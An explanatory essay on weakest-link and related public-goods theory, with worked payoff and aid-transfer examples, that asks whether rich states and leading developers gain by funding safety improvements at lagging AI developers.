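# Helping the weakest contributors to global public goods, and whether the approach suits AI safety

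## Public goods that depend on the smallest contribution

A public good is available to everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. In *What Are Global Public Goods?*, Chin (2021) gives a fireworks display as a local example and national defence as a national one. Other public goods cross borders. If a programme wipes out the parasitic worm that causes river blindness in equatorial Africa, everyone in the region benefits, whichever country paid. In *Regional Public Goods*, Arce and Sandler (2002) use this case to explain that such goods are usually underfunded because each country would rather let its neighbours pay, which economists call free riding.

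Some public goods are only as good as the smallest contribution anyone makes to them, so a rich country that doubles its own effort may get nothing for the money. Sandler and other economists conclude that richer parties should spend some of that money on helping the weakest contributors do more.

### Four aggregation rules

A public good's aggregation rule determines how separate contributions combine into the total amount. The table shows four such rules, where G is the total and g₁ to gₙ are the contributions of n parties. The last column applies each rule to contributions of 2, 5 and 9 units.

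| Rule | Formula | Example | Total from 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions | 16 |
| Weakest-link | G = min(g₁, …, gₙ) | A dyke around an island | 2 |
| Weaker-link | G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ, contributions ranked from smallest to largest, weights falling | Eradicating a crop pest | 6.75, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ |
| Best-shot | G = max(g₁, …, gₙ) | Finding a cure for a disease | 9 |

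Under summation, it doesn't matter who contributes, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The best-shot rule counts only the leading effort, so once one laboratory has the cure, a second laboratory's work on it adds nothing.

The weaker-link formula comes from Hirshleifer's (1985) *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to an earlier article. The formula becomes a plain sum when every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule when the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Between these extremes, every contribution adds to the total, and the smallest counts most. With the weights in the table, one more unit from the lowest contributor raises the total by 1, while one more from the highest raises it by a quarter.

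Strict weakest-link goods may be rather rare. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that the extreme rules seldom describe real problems between countries and that the softer versions fit better. For example, a country that fights a crop pest harder than the neighbour that does least still gets some benefit from the extra effort. Most of the theory nevertheless starts with the strict case, which is easier to reason about.

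### Hirshleifer's island

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant owns a stretch of coast and decides how high a dyke to build on it. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody. The islanders' protection is therefore G = min(g₁, …, gₙ), where gᵢ is the height of owner i's dyke. An economics blog post, *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), retells the story with four owners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. If Carl's dyke is the lowest, Andy gets no extra protection by building his own higher.

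Hirshleifer thought the islanders would manage well, because none of them could rely on somebody else's dyke. If Andy expects the other three to build high, Andy does best to build high too, since a lower dyke would save some effort but mean flooding, and staying dry is worth the effort.

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reprints a two-party game from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. Each party can contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. The next table shows one party's net payoff in this game and in a summation game made up for comparison, where each contribution costs the contributor 3 and gives both parties a benefit of 2.

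| This party | The other party | Payoff, weakest-link | Payoff, summation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Contributes | 1 | 1 |
| Contributes | Holds back | −1 | −1 |
| Holds back | Contributes | 0 | 2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the third row. In the summation game, a party does better by holding back, whether the other contributes (2 rather than 1) or not (0 rather than −1). Both therefore hold back and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had contributed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the weakest-link game, a party whose partner contributes gets 1 by contributing and 0 by holding back. A party that feels sure of the other will therefore contribute without a treaty or penalty to compel it. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each party needs assurance that the other will contribute.

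The two parties may well continue to go without the good. Both contributing and both holding back are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party gains by changing its choice alone. A party that contributes while the other holds back bears a cost of 1 and achieves nothing. If p is the probability that the other party contributes, contributing yields 2p − 1 on average and holding back yields 0, so contributing is better only when p is above one half. (In a third equilibrium, each party contributes with probability one half.) More generally, p must exceed the cost divided by the benefit.

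Cooperation becomes much harder as the number of parties grows, because a single defector is enough to deprive everyone of the benefit. If the cost and benefit stay the same but there are ten parties, each contributing independently with the same probability, that probability must be above about 93 per cent before contributing is worthwhile. With 190 parties, roughly the number of countries in the world, it must be above 99.6 per cent.

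Dykes can also be built to more than two heights, which adds more equilibria. Suppose every other owner has built to two metres. Building to three costs more and keeps out no more water, while stopping at one lets the sea in sooner, so two metres is the best reply. The same argument works for any common height up to the point where some owner would no longer think the extra protection worth its cost. In Hirshleifer's 1985 diagram of two owners, these equilibria lie where the two best-reply curves overlap along the diagonal. Hirshleifer took the highest point of the overlap as the outcome. It is the best equilibrium for both owners, but the game does not guarantee that they will reach it.

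Experiments have given mixed support to that optimism. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found, as the theory predicted, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. *Flooding and the weak link game* reports that in many later experiments people usually settled on one of the worse outcomes, each giving little because they expected little from the rest. The order of play may partly explain the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer had their subjects move in sequence. In the two-party game above, a second mover who has seen the first contribute earns 1 by matching it and 0 by not matching, so the first mover can contribute without much worry. Players who choose at the same time can only guess what the others will do. If this explanation is right, making contributions visible could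 do much to raise contributions among equals, without any payments between them.

The assurance game also depends on the smallest contribution alone determining the benefit. If effort above the minimum has some value too, parties can again have a reason to free-ride. Arce and Sandler's 2001 article analyzes two such "weaker-link" games, in which each party gives 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In the first, matching contributions are still equilibria at every level, but so are outcomes in which one party gives a unit more than the other. In the second, benefits tail off faster. Two parties who give 2 units each earn 4 apiece, but either could earn 4.5 by dropping to 1 unit, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibria without random play, one party gives a single unit and earns 1, while the other gives nothing and earns 3.

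### When one party is poorer

So far the two owners have been alike. If one is rich and the other poor, assurance that the neighbour will build a high dyke is no longer enough, because the poor owner may still not think a high dyke is worth the money.

In an invented example, when the dykes stand at h metres, the rich owner values further height at 12 − h per metre and the poor owner at 8 − h. Each pays 3 per metre for their own stretch. Left alone, the rich owner would build to 9 metres and the poor one to 5. The island would be safe only to 5 metres, and any height the rich owner added beyond that would be wasted. Yet at 5 metres the two together value further height at 10 per metre (7 plus 3), and raising both stretches costs only 6, so they would jointly gain by building to 7 metres. The rich owner's own valuation at 5 metres, 7, also exceeds the cost of raising both stretches, so the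 rich owner would gain by paying to raise both from there, even if indifferent to the neighbour.

Brooks reaches the same starting point with two owners who want different amounts of protection. The lower demand sets the level for both, and if one owner wants no dyke at all, the other has no reason to build on the coast either. Brooks then raises an objection that matters for every use of the model. The owner who wants more protection can build a wall across the middle of the island and enclose their own land completely. On a square island split into two halves, that means walling three side-lengths instead of two, which costs more but makes the owner independent of the neighbour.

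A rich party with a weak neighbour can therefore either pay for the neighbour's defences or fence itself off, and fencing itself off may be cheaper or easier to control. But Brooks finds that separation can require more building. If one owner walls all the way round their land and the other then builds only along the remaining coast, they build five side-lengths of wall between them, where a joint dyke would need four. So co-operation can still be the better choice, but partly because it saves on building, which is not the reason Hirshleifer gave. A good is strictly weakest-link only where an inner wall is impossible or prohibitively expensive.

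### Sandler's case for helping the weakest

Arce and Sandler argue that no country in a region has a reason to contribute more than the poorest one does, but that the result can be efficient if aid raises the poorest country's contribution to the level the others want. Sandler therefore advises rich countries to strengthen the weakest contributors.

This advice depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Under summation, moving money between countries that already contribute to a pure public good can leave the total unchanged, because the countries that receive the money contribute more and those that gave it up contribute less by the same amount. Economists call this neutrality, and it depends on one country's contribution being a perfect substitute for another's. On Anarchia, contributions are not perfect substitutes, because only extra height on the poor stretch of the dyke improves anyone's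 protection. Moving money from the rich stretch to the poor one therefore raises the level of protection for everyone, provided the money is spent on the dyke.

Disease surveillance is the standard example. When plague broke out in India in 1994, the region lacked monitoring stations, and information about the outbreak was late and poor. According to Arce and Sandler, the least reliable reports determine how well prepared a whole region is. Quarantine and inspection against agricultural pests work similarly. A country that lets a pest in can undo its neighbours' precautions, unless those neighbours also watch the borders they share with it, a version of Brooks's inner wall.

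Air-traffic control is a faster-moving example, and it shows that the weakest link need not be poor. On 17 June 2000, a four-hour computer failure at London's Heathrow airport disrupted flights across much of Europe and delayed some by 48 hours.

Financial supervision fits the island story less well. Before the Basle Accord of 1988, in which the Group of Ten countries agreed on common capital requirements, international banks exploited differences between national rules, and governments were tempted to loosen their own rules to keep their banks competitive. Arce and Sandler class this as a weakest-link problem, and the damage from a lax supervisor does spread. But a lax supervisor also attracts business, whereas a low dyke on Anarchia only saves its owner earth and labour. If holding back while the other party contributes brought in extra business worth 2, the 0 in the third row of the payoff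 table would become a 2, and the assurance game would turn into the prisoner's dilemma beside it. Paying for more bank inspectors would not remove that temptation. The Accord relied on shared rules and closely co-ordinated national regulation.

Arce and Sandler have reservations about aid even where the model fits. A country that expects donors to make up its shortfall has a reason to do less itself. It can also matter whether donors send money or do the work themselves, because a donor may be better than the recipient at producing the good.

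The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence, where some states and developers are far ahead in capability and others fall short on safety. It would make sense for the leaders to pay for safety improvements by those who fall short only if everyone's safety depended heavily on the least careful party, that party lacked the means to improve more than the will, and the help did not also make it a stronger rival.

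## Checking whether safety depends on the least careful party

Before spending any money, a donor can check for weakest-link structure by asking two questions. Would the total rise if only the lowest contribution rose? Would the total stay the same if every contribution except the lowest rose? For a strict weakest-link good, both answers are yes. The table shows the answers for the four aggregation rules, again starting from contributions of 2, 5 and 9.

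| Rule | Total now | Lowest rises by 1 | Other two rise by 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Weaker-link, weights 1, ½, ¼ | 6.75 | 7.75 | 7.5 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

People tend to forget the second question. Under summation, the total also rises when the lowest contributor does more, so a donor who asked only the first question might pay to help the weakest party when helping anyone would have worked as well.

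The answers hold only for small increases. Raising the lowest contribution from 2 to 8 lifts a weakest-link total only to 5, because the middle contributor, at 5, is then the lowest. If two parties tie for last place, raising only one party's contribution doesn't raise the total, so the donor has to help both.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer systems, where programmers and administrators each decide how much effort to put in. Each party gains a value v if the system works and bears a cost c per unit of effort. When efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio of v to c determines how reliable the system is, and the rest free-ride. When only the lowest effort counts, the party with the lowest ratio determines reliability. If parties differ in their costs, a larger group is likely to have a higher maximum ratio and a lower minimum, so adding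 parties tends to improve reliability when efforts add up and reduce it in the weakest-link case.

### Weaker-link and threshold goods

In many real cases, the answer to the first question is clearly yes and the answer to the second is partly no. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) covers these cases with a single formula, G = (β₁g₁^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the βs are fixed weights and ρ measures how well one contribution can substitute for another. When ρ and all the weights equal 1, the formula is a plain sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the weakest-link rule.

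With equal weights, a small increase in the lowest contribution is worth (highest ÷ lowest)^(1−ρ) times as much as the same increase in the highest. For contributions of 2 and 9, this multiplier is 1 when ρ is 1, about 2 when ρ is ½, and about 20 when ρ is −1. A donor can therefore compare a rough estimate of the multiplier with the cost of a unit of effort in each place, without having to prove that the good is strictly weakest-link.

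Cornes and Hartley also find that when ρ is below zero, a higher total makes each party's contribution more productive. If ρ is low enough, parties respond to a higher total by giving more. Helping the weakest could then lead everyone else to give more, whereas under summation they would give less.

Threshold goods provide their main benefit only when contributions pass a certain level, as when enough people have had a vaccine to stop an outbreak. Raising the lowest contribution may achieve nothing until that level is passed. Often nobody knows where the threshold is.

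Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested the effect of this ignorance. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Contributing cost a student €0.10 per token for the first ten and €0.50 per token for the next ten. Each token contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group missed its threshold, every member lost €15. In the weakest-link groups, each student had to reach the threshold individually. In the summation groups, the ten students' contributions had to total ten times that threshold.

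Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person. Others knew only that it was between 14 and 16, and others that it was between 10 and 20, with every whole number equally likely. The summation groups had matching ranges for their combined total. Before the round reported below, the students exchanged non-binding pledges.

| What students knew about the threshold | Average chance of success, weakest-link | Average chance of success, summation |
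|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 a head | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

The weakest-link groups did best when they knew the threshold and worst when they did not. (The differences within the summation column are not statistically significant.) Theory had suggested the opposite for the wide range, since weakest-link groups could settle on any common contribution from 10 to 20, while summation groups had no equilibrium in which everyone gave the same positive amount.

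Uncertainty hardly changed average contributions, and a few low contributors caused most of the harm. With a known threshold, 99 per cent of the weakest-link students gave at least 15 tokens. With the wide range, 17 per cent gave fewer than 15 and 5 per cent gave nothing. At that rate, a random group of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one student who gives nothing, and the others cannot make up for it.

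Pledges helped a great deal when the threshold was known. In an earlier round without them, only 30 per cent of weakest-link groups reached it. But with the wide range, pledges raised the average chance of success only from 2 to 15 per cent. The summation results conflict with earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which uncertainty cut success from 80 to 7 per cent. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their students kept their pledges more faithfully, perhaps because they had no practice rounds where they could see others break theirs.

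AI developers are in something like the wide-range condition, since nobody knows how much care is enough to prevent a disaster. A published safety standard would at least give them a common target, although it might be the wrong one. Varian reaches a similar point through liability law. If whoever causes a failure must compensate the others in full, the others have no reason to take care themselves, so the rule fails when the system needs care from everyone. A negligence rule works better, because a court sets a level of due care and a party pays only if it fell short. Each party then does best to meet the standard if the others do, and they all know which of the many possible equilibria to aim for.

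### Research, misuse and accidents

"AI safety" covers several goods with different aggregation rules. Safety research is close to a best-shot good, because if one laboratory discovers a reliable way to stop a model from helping with weapons, every other developer can in principle copy it. Paying the weakest research group to catch up would be a poor way to speed up such a discovery.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the best-shot part of the work, discovering the methods, was finished, but some developers had not applied them.

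Misuse is close to a weakest-link problem because attackers can choose which model to attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking the safeguards on leading models varied more than a hundredfold, so an attacker who fails with one model has good reason to try another. But the attacker also needs a model capable enough to do the harm, so the weakest link is whichever sufficiently capable model costs least to break. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

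| Model | Capability | Cost of breaking its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $20,000 |
| B | 80 | $5,000 |
| C | 60 | $50 |

For a harm that requires a capability of 50, the attacker uses model C and pays $50. Better safeguards on C would raise that cost to at most $5,000, because the attacker would then switch to B. For a harm that requires 70, C isn't capable enough to be useful, so spending on its safeguards provides no protection. For a harm that requires 85, only A's safeguards matter, even though they are the best of the three. A donor therefore has to decide which harm it wants to prevent before looking for the weakest party.

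The answer can also change quickly. According to the Singapore document, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Users can remove their safeguards fairly easily, and developers cannot recall the models after release. If C is an open-weight model and its successor reaches a capability of 80, the cost of a harm that requires 70 falls from $5,000 to almost nothing. No donor can then raise the lowest contribution, because copies of the model are already on thousands of computers, so help would have to reach the developer before release.

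Misuse departs from the strict weakest-link rule in two ways. First, some people who would misuse a model don't look for the one with the weakest safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of open-weight release, allows for safeguards that skilled users can remove but that still deter opportunistic ones. In that analysis, whether such safeguards do more good than harm depends on how much misuse they deter and how much they hinder defenders. Better safeguards on the most popular model can therefore reduce opportunistic misuse even when a less protected model is available.

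The other departure is a version of Brooks's inner wall. The Singapore document calls for research on faster repair of software vulnerabilities and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both would reduce the damage an attacker could do with any model, including the least protected one.

Accidents follow a third pattern. Suppose any of n developers could cause a disaster that harms everyone, developer i does so with probability pᵢ, and the failures are independent. Then

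P(no disaster) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose there are five developers, four with a risk of 1 per cent each and one with a risk of 20 per cent. These figures, too, are only illustrations.

| Change | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 77% |
| The riskiest developer falls from 20% to 5% | 0.99⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 91% |
| The other four fall from 1% to zero | 0.80 = 80% |

Making four developers perfectly safe gains 3 percentage points, while making the fifth merely better gains 14. The resemblance to a weakest-link good is partly misleading, because when all the risks are small, the product is close to 1 minus their sum, and accidents behave much like a summation good. Taking one percentage point off the riskiest developer's risk adds 0.96 points to the total, and taking one point off a careful developer's risk adds nearly as much, 0.78. The riskiest developer stands out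 because it accounts for 20 of the 24 points of risk that could be removed.

The riskiest developer's risk is probably also easier to reduce. *Safety and performance with competing managers* uses the product rule and assumes that a manager with s units of safety avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). A developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster has 4 units, and 15 more would raise that chance to 95 per cent. A developer at 99 per cent already has 99 units, and the same 15 would raise its chance to about 99.1 per cent. On these assumptions, giving the 15 units to the riskiest developer raises the chance that no developer causes a disaster by 14 percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point for giving them to a careful developer.

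Under the product rule, the number of developers also matters, as in Varian's analysis. If each developer has a 1 per cent risk of causing a disaster, the chance of no disaster is 95 per cent with five developers but 82 per cent with twenty. Raising every laggard to the leaders' safety standard would therefore not be enough if the number of developers kept growing.

The assumption that the developers' risks are independent is doubtful. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, notes the concern that AI agents built from the same components may share vulnerabilities. In the extreme case, the other four developers in the example would fail only when the riskiest one did. The chance of no disaster would then be 80 per cent, and removing the other four developers' risks would not raise it, so safety would be an exact weakest-link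 good. But a single repair may fix a shared flaw for every developer, and finding that repair is a best-shot problem.

Anthropic has changed its commitments because of a weakest-link argument. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe.

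The product rule alone does not support that conclusion. If one of the four careful developers in the example stopped work altogether, the chance of no disaster would rise from 77 to 78 per cent. A pause would make things worse only if the developer had also been reducing risks that come from others. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Its case therefore depends heavily on the best-shot part of AI safety, and on Anthropic being good at it. The company also has a commercial interest in not pausing.

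### When the most capable developer matters more

In the product rule, pᵢ is a single number, but a developer's risk depends on both its models' capabilities and how carefully it works. One simple way to separate the two is to write pᵢ = aᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the chance of a serious failure, which falls with care, and aᵢ is the chance that such a failure becomes a global disaster, which rises with capability.

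Suppose one developer leads in capability and is fairly careful, while another lags in safety and has much weaker models. One unit of effort would lower the leader's chance of failure by 2 percentage points and the laggard's by 20, because the laggard has not yet made the easy improvements.

| | Leader in capability | Laggard in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure (u) | 10% | 50% |
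| Chance that a failure becomes a disaster (a) | 50% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster (a × u) | 5% | 1% |
| Failure chance after one unit of effort | 8% | 30% |
| Risk of disaster after one unit of effort | 4% | 0.6% |

The next unit of effort is better used at the leader, where it cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point, compared with 0.4 of a point at the laggard. This is true even though the laggard is five times as likely to have a serious failure and effort there removes ten times as many failures. The benefit of a unit of effort is roughly *a* multiplied by the resulting reduction in *u*.

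If the other figures stay the same, helping the laggard becomes the better use of effort once its models are capable enough that about 5 per cent of its failures would turn into disasters. If developers outside the frontier catch up within a year or so, a donor whose help takes two years to work should judge the recipient by the models it will have when the help takes effect.

### AI safety as a global public good

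*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) also divides AI safety by aggregation rule, though differently. It puts shared assessment standards under aggregate effort; basic safety capability and monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI under weakest link; and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) under best shot. The weakest-link category is probably too broad if risk depends on capability, because a country that runs only weak models may need better oversight to protect its own citizens without being a danger to anyone else.

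They call AI safety a public good because a developer bears the cost of safety but cannot charge for most of the benefit, so markets are likely to provide too little of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes the same point about developers that slow down to invest in safety, and adds that they fall behind competitors. This competitive loss, which models of technology races also include, makes AI safety less like an assurance game and more like a prisoner's dilemma.

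The label may also have practical uses. Blomquist and colleagues argue that it gives governments a reason to spend public money and to borrow institutions from climate and health policy. They also suggest that a few powerful states, which economists would call a privileged group, might gain enough from safety to provide some of it whatever others did. If such a group exists, a rich state might pay for a poorer one's safety without waiting for a treaty.

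Some of the objections in the same paper concern responsibility. A few companies and states create most of the risk, and calling safety everyone's job may understate their responsibility. Companies may invest less in safety advances if they expect to have to share them. Developing countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their growth, as many saw limits on emissions, and may distrust rules written by the most powerful states. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that the computing power, money and specialists needed for safety research are ordinary scarce resources, even if the resulting knowledge is a public good.

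The most serious objection for a donor is that safety and capability are hard to separate, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety measures require advanced capabilities, and some produce dual-use knowledge, which improves both safety and capability. This overlap also makes it easier for developers to present ordinary capability work as safety work, which is called safety-washing.

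In the example above, help that cut the laggard's chance of failure from 50 to 30 per cent lowered its risk of disaster from 1 to 0.6 per cent. If the same help also made its models more capable, so that 4 per cent of failures became disasters instead of 2, the risk would rise to 1.2 per cent even though the laggard was more careful. Help reduces the risk only if u falls by a larger factor than a rises.

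Blomquist and colleagues try to sort safety work by whether it can be separated from capability. They count tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures, audit tools and shutdown mechanisms as separable. The entangled work includes alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing very capable systems. The division is not stable, because they use interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as their example of entanglement and later name interpretability tools among the things that developers might credibly separate. A donor would have to judge each tool rather than rely on the name of the field.

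Later work has mostly built on the paper rather than disputed it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, examine the entanglement problem area by area in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They think rivals could more easily cooperate on shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems than on infrastructure or evaluations. The Singapore document cites both papers in support of "areas of mutual interest", which it describes as areas where competitors would lose little by cooperating. It includes some risk evaluations among these areas, although Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations harder to cooperate on, without ruling them out.

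## Calculating when help pays the donor

A rich party can lose by helping the weakest contributor, even when the good is strictly weakest-link. The donor gives up money, the recipient will probably spend some of it on other things, and the donor then has to raise its own contribution to match the recipient's. Economists have worked out when the extra public good is worth these costs, starting from the summation case, where a transfer achieves nothing.

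### Why a transfer changes nothing under summation

In this example, two countries have wealth of 6 and 4. Each divides its wealth between private consumption and a public good, and wants its private consumption to be half the total amount of the public good. The table shows what happens under two aggregation rules if the richer country gives 1 unit of its wealth to the poorer one.

| | Wealth | Contributions | Consumption | Public good |
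|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, before | 6 and 4 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
| Summation, after | 5 and 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
| Weakest-link, before | 6 and 4 | 2.67 and 2.67 | 3.33 and 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Weakest-link, after | 5 and 5 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 3.33 |

Under summation, the changes in contributions cancel out, leaving both countries exactly as well off as before. This neutrality result goes back to a 1983 article by Peter Warr. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, apply it to aid and find that it still holds when the donor moves first and the recipient responds. The donor would do just as well to contribute the money directly to the public good. The result requires that both countries contribute before and after the transfer and produce the good at the same cost.

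Under the weakest-link rule, the same gift raises the public good from 2.67 to 3.33. But it also halves the donor's consumption, leaving the donor about 8 per cent worse off on the utility measure introduced below. A higher level of the good is therefore not enough reason for a self-interested donor to pay.

Jayaraman and Kanbur wrote when support for aid had weakened after the Cold War and some people hoped global public goods would provide a new reason to give it. They asked what a donor should do if it cared only about its own welfare.

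| Type of public good | Best choice for a self-interested donor |
|---|---|
| Summation, equal costs | Indifferent between giving money and contributing itself |
| Summation, unequal costs | Give money if the recipient produces the good more cheaply; otherwise only contribute itself |
| Weakest-link | Contribute itself, and also give money if it values the good highly enough |
| Best-shot | Only contribute itself |

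If the United States can cut emissions more cheaply than Bangladesh, for example, it should cut its own. But it cannot preserve the Amazon's wildlife by acting at home, so it has to give Brazil the means to protect it.

For weakest-link goods, their condition is that a donor gains from giving if it values another unit of the public good at more than the price of providing it. Suppose the recipient puts a fraction f of any extra money into the public good. To raise the total by 1, the donor must give the recipient 1/f and add 1 to its own contribution, so the price is 1 + 1/f. In the example above, f is two-thirds, so the price is 2.5. The richer country values another unit at exactly 2.5 before the transfer, so it gains nothing from a very small gift and loses from a larger one.

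Simon Vicary had already extended Hirshleifer's island to include transfers in 1990. One of Vicary's examples, which Brooks reports, is a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship. The owner of a fast ship might well pay for a better engine in the slow one. Such payments, in Vicary's words, can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". Vicary also held that everyone has to contribute something if the good is to exist at all, so help is most valuable when the weakest party would otherwise contribute nothing. (Brooks's inner wall is an exception.)

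### How much the donor should give

Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, set out a simple version of the income-transfer case, in which the recipient may spend the money as it likes. The donor has wealth R, the recipient has wealth p, and together they have W. Each values its own consumption c and the public good G according to

u = A · c^(1−a) · G^a,

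where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the public good matters. (A only sets the scale.) A party with these preferences would spend a fraction a of its wealth on the good if the other party were certain to match it.

Without help, the recipient contributes ap. The donor would like a higher level but has no reason to exceed this one, so G = ap. Now let the donor give t, which raises the recipient's wealth to x = p + t. The recipient contributes ax, the donor matches it, and G = ax. The donor is left with

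c = R − t − ax = W − (1 + a)x

to consume. It therefore chooses x to maximize

(W − (1 + a)x)^(1−a) · (ax)^a.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

a/x = (1 − a)(1 + a) / (W − (1 + a)x),

which simplifies to

x = W · a/(1 + a).

The donor wants the recipient to own a share a/(1 + a) of their joint wealth. If the recipient owns less than that, the donor gives exactly enough to make up the difference. Otherwise, the donor gives nothing.

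Suppose that total wealth is 10, a is 2/3, and the donor starts with 8.25 and the recipient with 1.75. The target share is (2/3)/(5/3), or 40 per cent, so the donor gives 2.25 to bring the recipient up to 4.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's wealth | 8.25 | 6 |
| Recipient's wealth | 1.75 | 4 |
| Public good | 1.17 | 2.67 |
| Donor's consumption | 7.08 | 3.33 |
| Recipient's consumption | 0.58 | 1.33 |
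| Donor's utility (A = 1) | 2.13 | 2.87 |
| Recipient's utility (A = 1) | 0.93 | 2.12 |

The donor is better off even though it consumes less than half as much as before. Its gain of 35 per cent is worth as much to it as having 35 per cent more of both consumption and the public good. Besides making the gift, the donor spends 1.5 more on its own contribution, so it pays 3.75 in total for 1.5 extra units of the good, which is again 2.5 per unit. The recipient keeps a third of the gift, 0.75, for its own consumption.

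The gain shrinks quickly as the recipient's share approaches the threshold. With a split of 6.25 to 3.75, the donor should give 0.25, but this makes it only 0.4 per cent better off. The cost of running an aid programme could easily exceed that gain.

The formula also penalizes a recipient that makes progress by itself. If the recipient's own wealth rose from 1.75 to 2.75, the target would rise only from 4 to 4.4, so the donor would cut its gift from 2.25 to 1.65, and the recipient would lose 60 per cent of what it had gained.

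When the public good matters less, the threshold falls. For a = 0.1 it is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, so with total wealth of 10 the donor helps only a recipient that owns less than 0.91. The donor gives nothing to a recipient that owns 1.75, even though that recipient contributes only 0.175. The recipient would put only a tenth of any gift into the public good, so another unit of the good would cost the donor 11, made up of a gift of 10 and a matching contribution of 1. The donor values that unit at about 5.

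Most of this fall comes from the donor's own lack of interest. If the two parties have different weights, the same steps give a threshold of (donor's a)/(1 + recipient's a). A donor with a weight of 0.1 facing a recipient with a weight of 2/3 has a threshold of 6 per cent. If the weights are swapped, the threshold is 61 per cent, which would mean handing most of the joint wealth to a recipient that hardly cares about the good. No real donor would do that, but this utility function makes the donor devote the same fraction of its resources to the good however expensive it becomes. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide when the recipient wants the good but cannot afford it, and a poor one when the recipient doesn't want it.

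### When there are many weak links

Lei and colleagues consider a single recipient, but their steps work equally well for n of them. Let one donor of wealth R face n recipients of wealth p each. The donor has to raise all of them together. If each ends up with x, then G = ax and the donor consumes

c = R − n(x − p) − ax = (R + np) − (n + a)x.

Maximizing as before gives x = a(R + np)/(n + a). The donor gives only if x is greater than p, which means that

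p/R < a/(n(1 − a) + a).

With one recipient, the right-hand side is a. This is the same threshold as before in a different form, because a recipient with two-thirds of the donor's wealth owns 40 per cent of the joint total. The next table shows how poor each recipient must be, relative to the donor, before help benefits the donor.

| Number of recipients | Highest p/R, a = 2/3 | Highest p/R, a = 0.1 |
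|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 29% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.1% |

If the donor has 8.25 as before, every recipient has 1.75 and a is 2/3, the donor's interest runs out at the eighth recipient.

| Number of recipients | Total given | Public good | Donor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 35% |
| 2 | 2.38 | 1.96 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.5% |
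| 7 | 0.23 | 1.19 | Less than 0.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 1.17 | None |

Without help, the donor values another unit of the public good at 12.1. With n recipients, a unit costs it 1 + 1.5n, which is 11.5 for seven recipients and 13 for eight. Help therefore pays the donor with seven recipients but not with eight.

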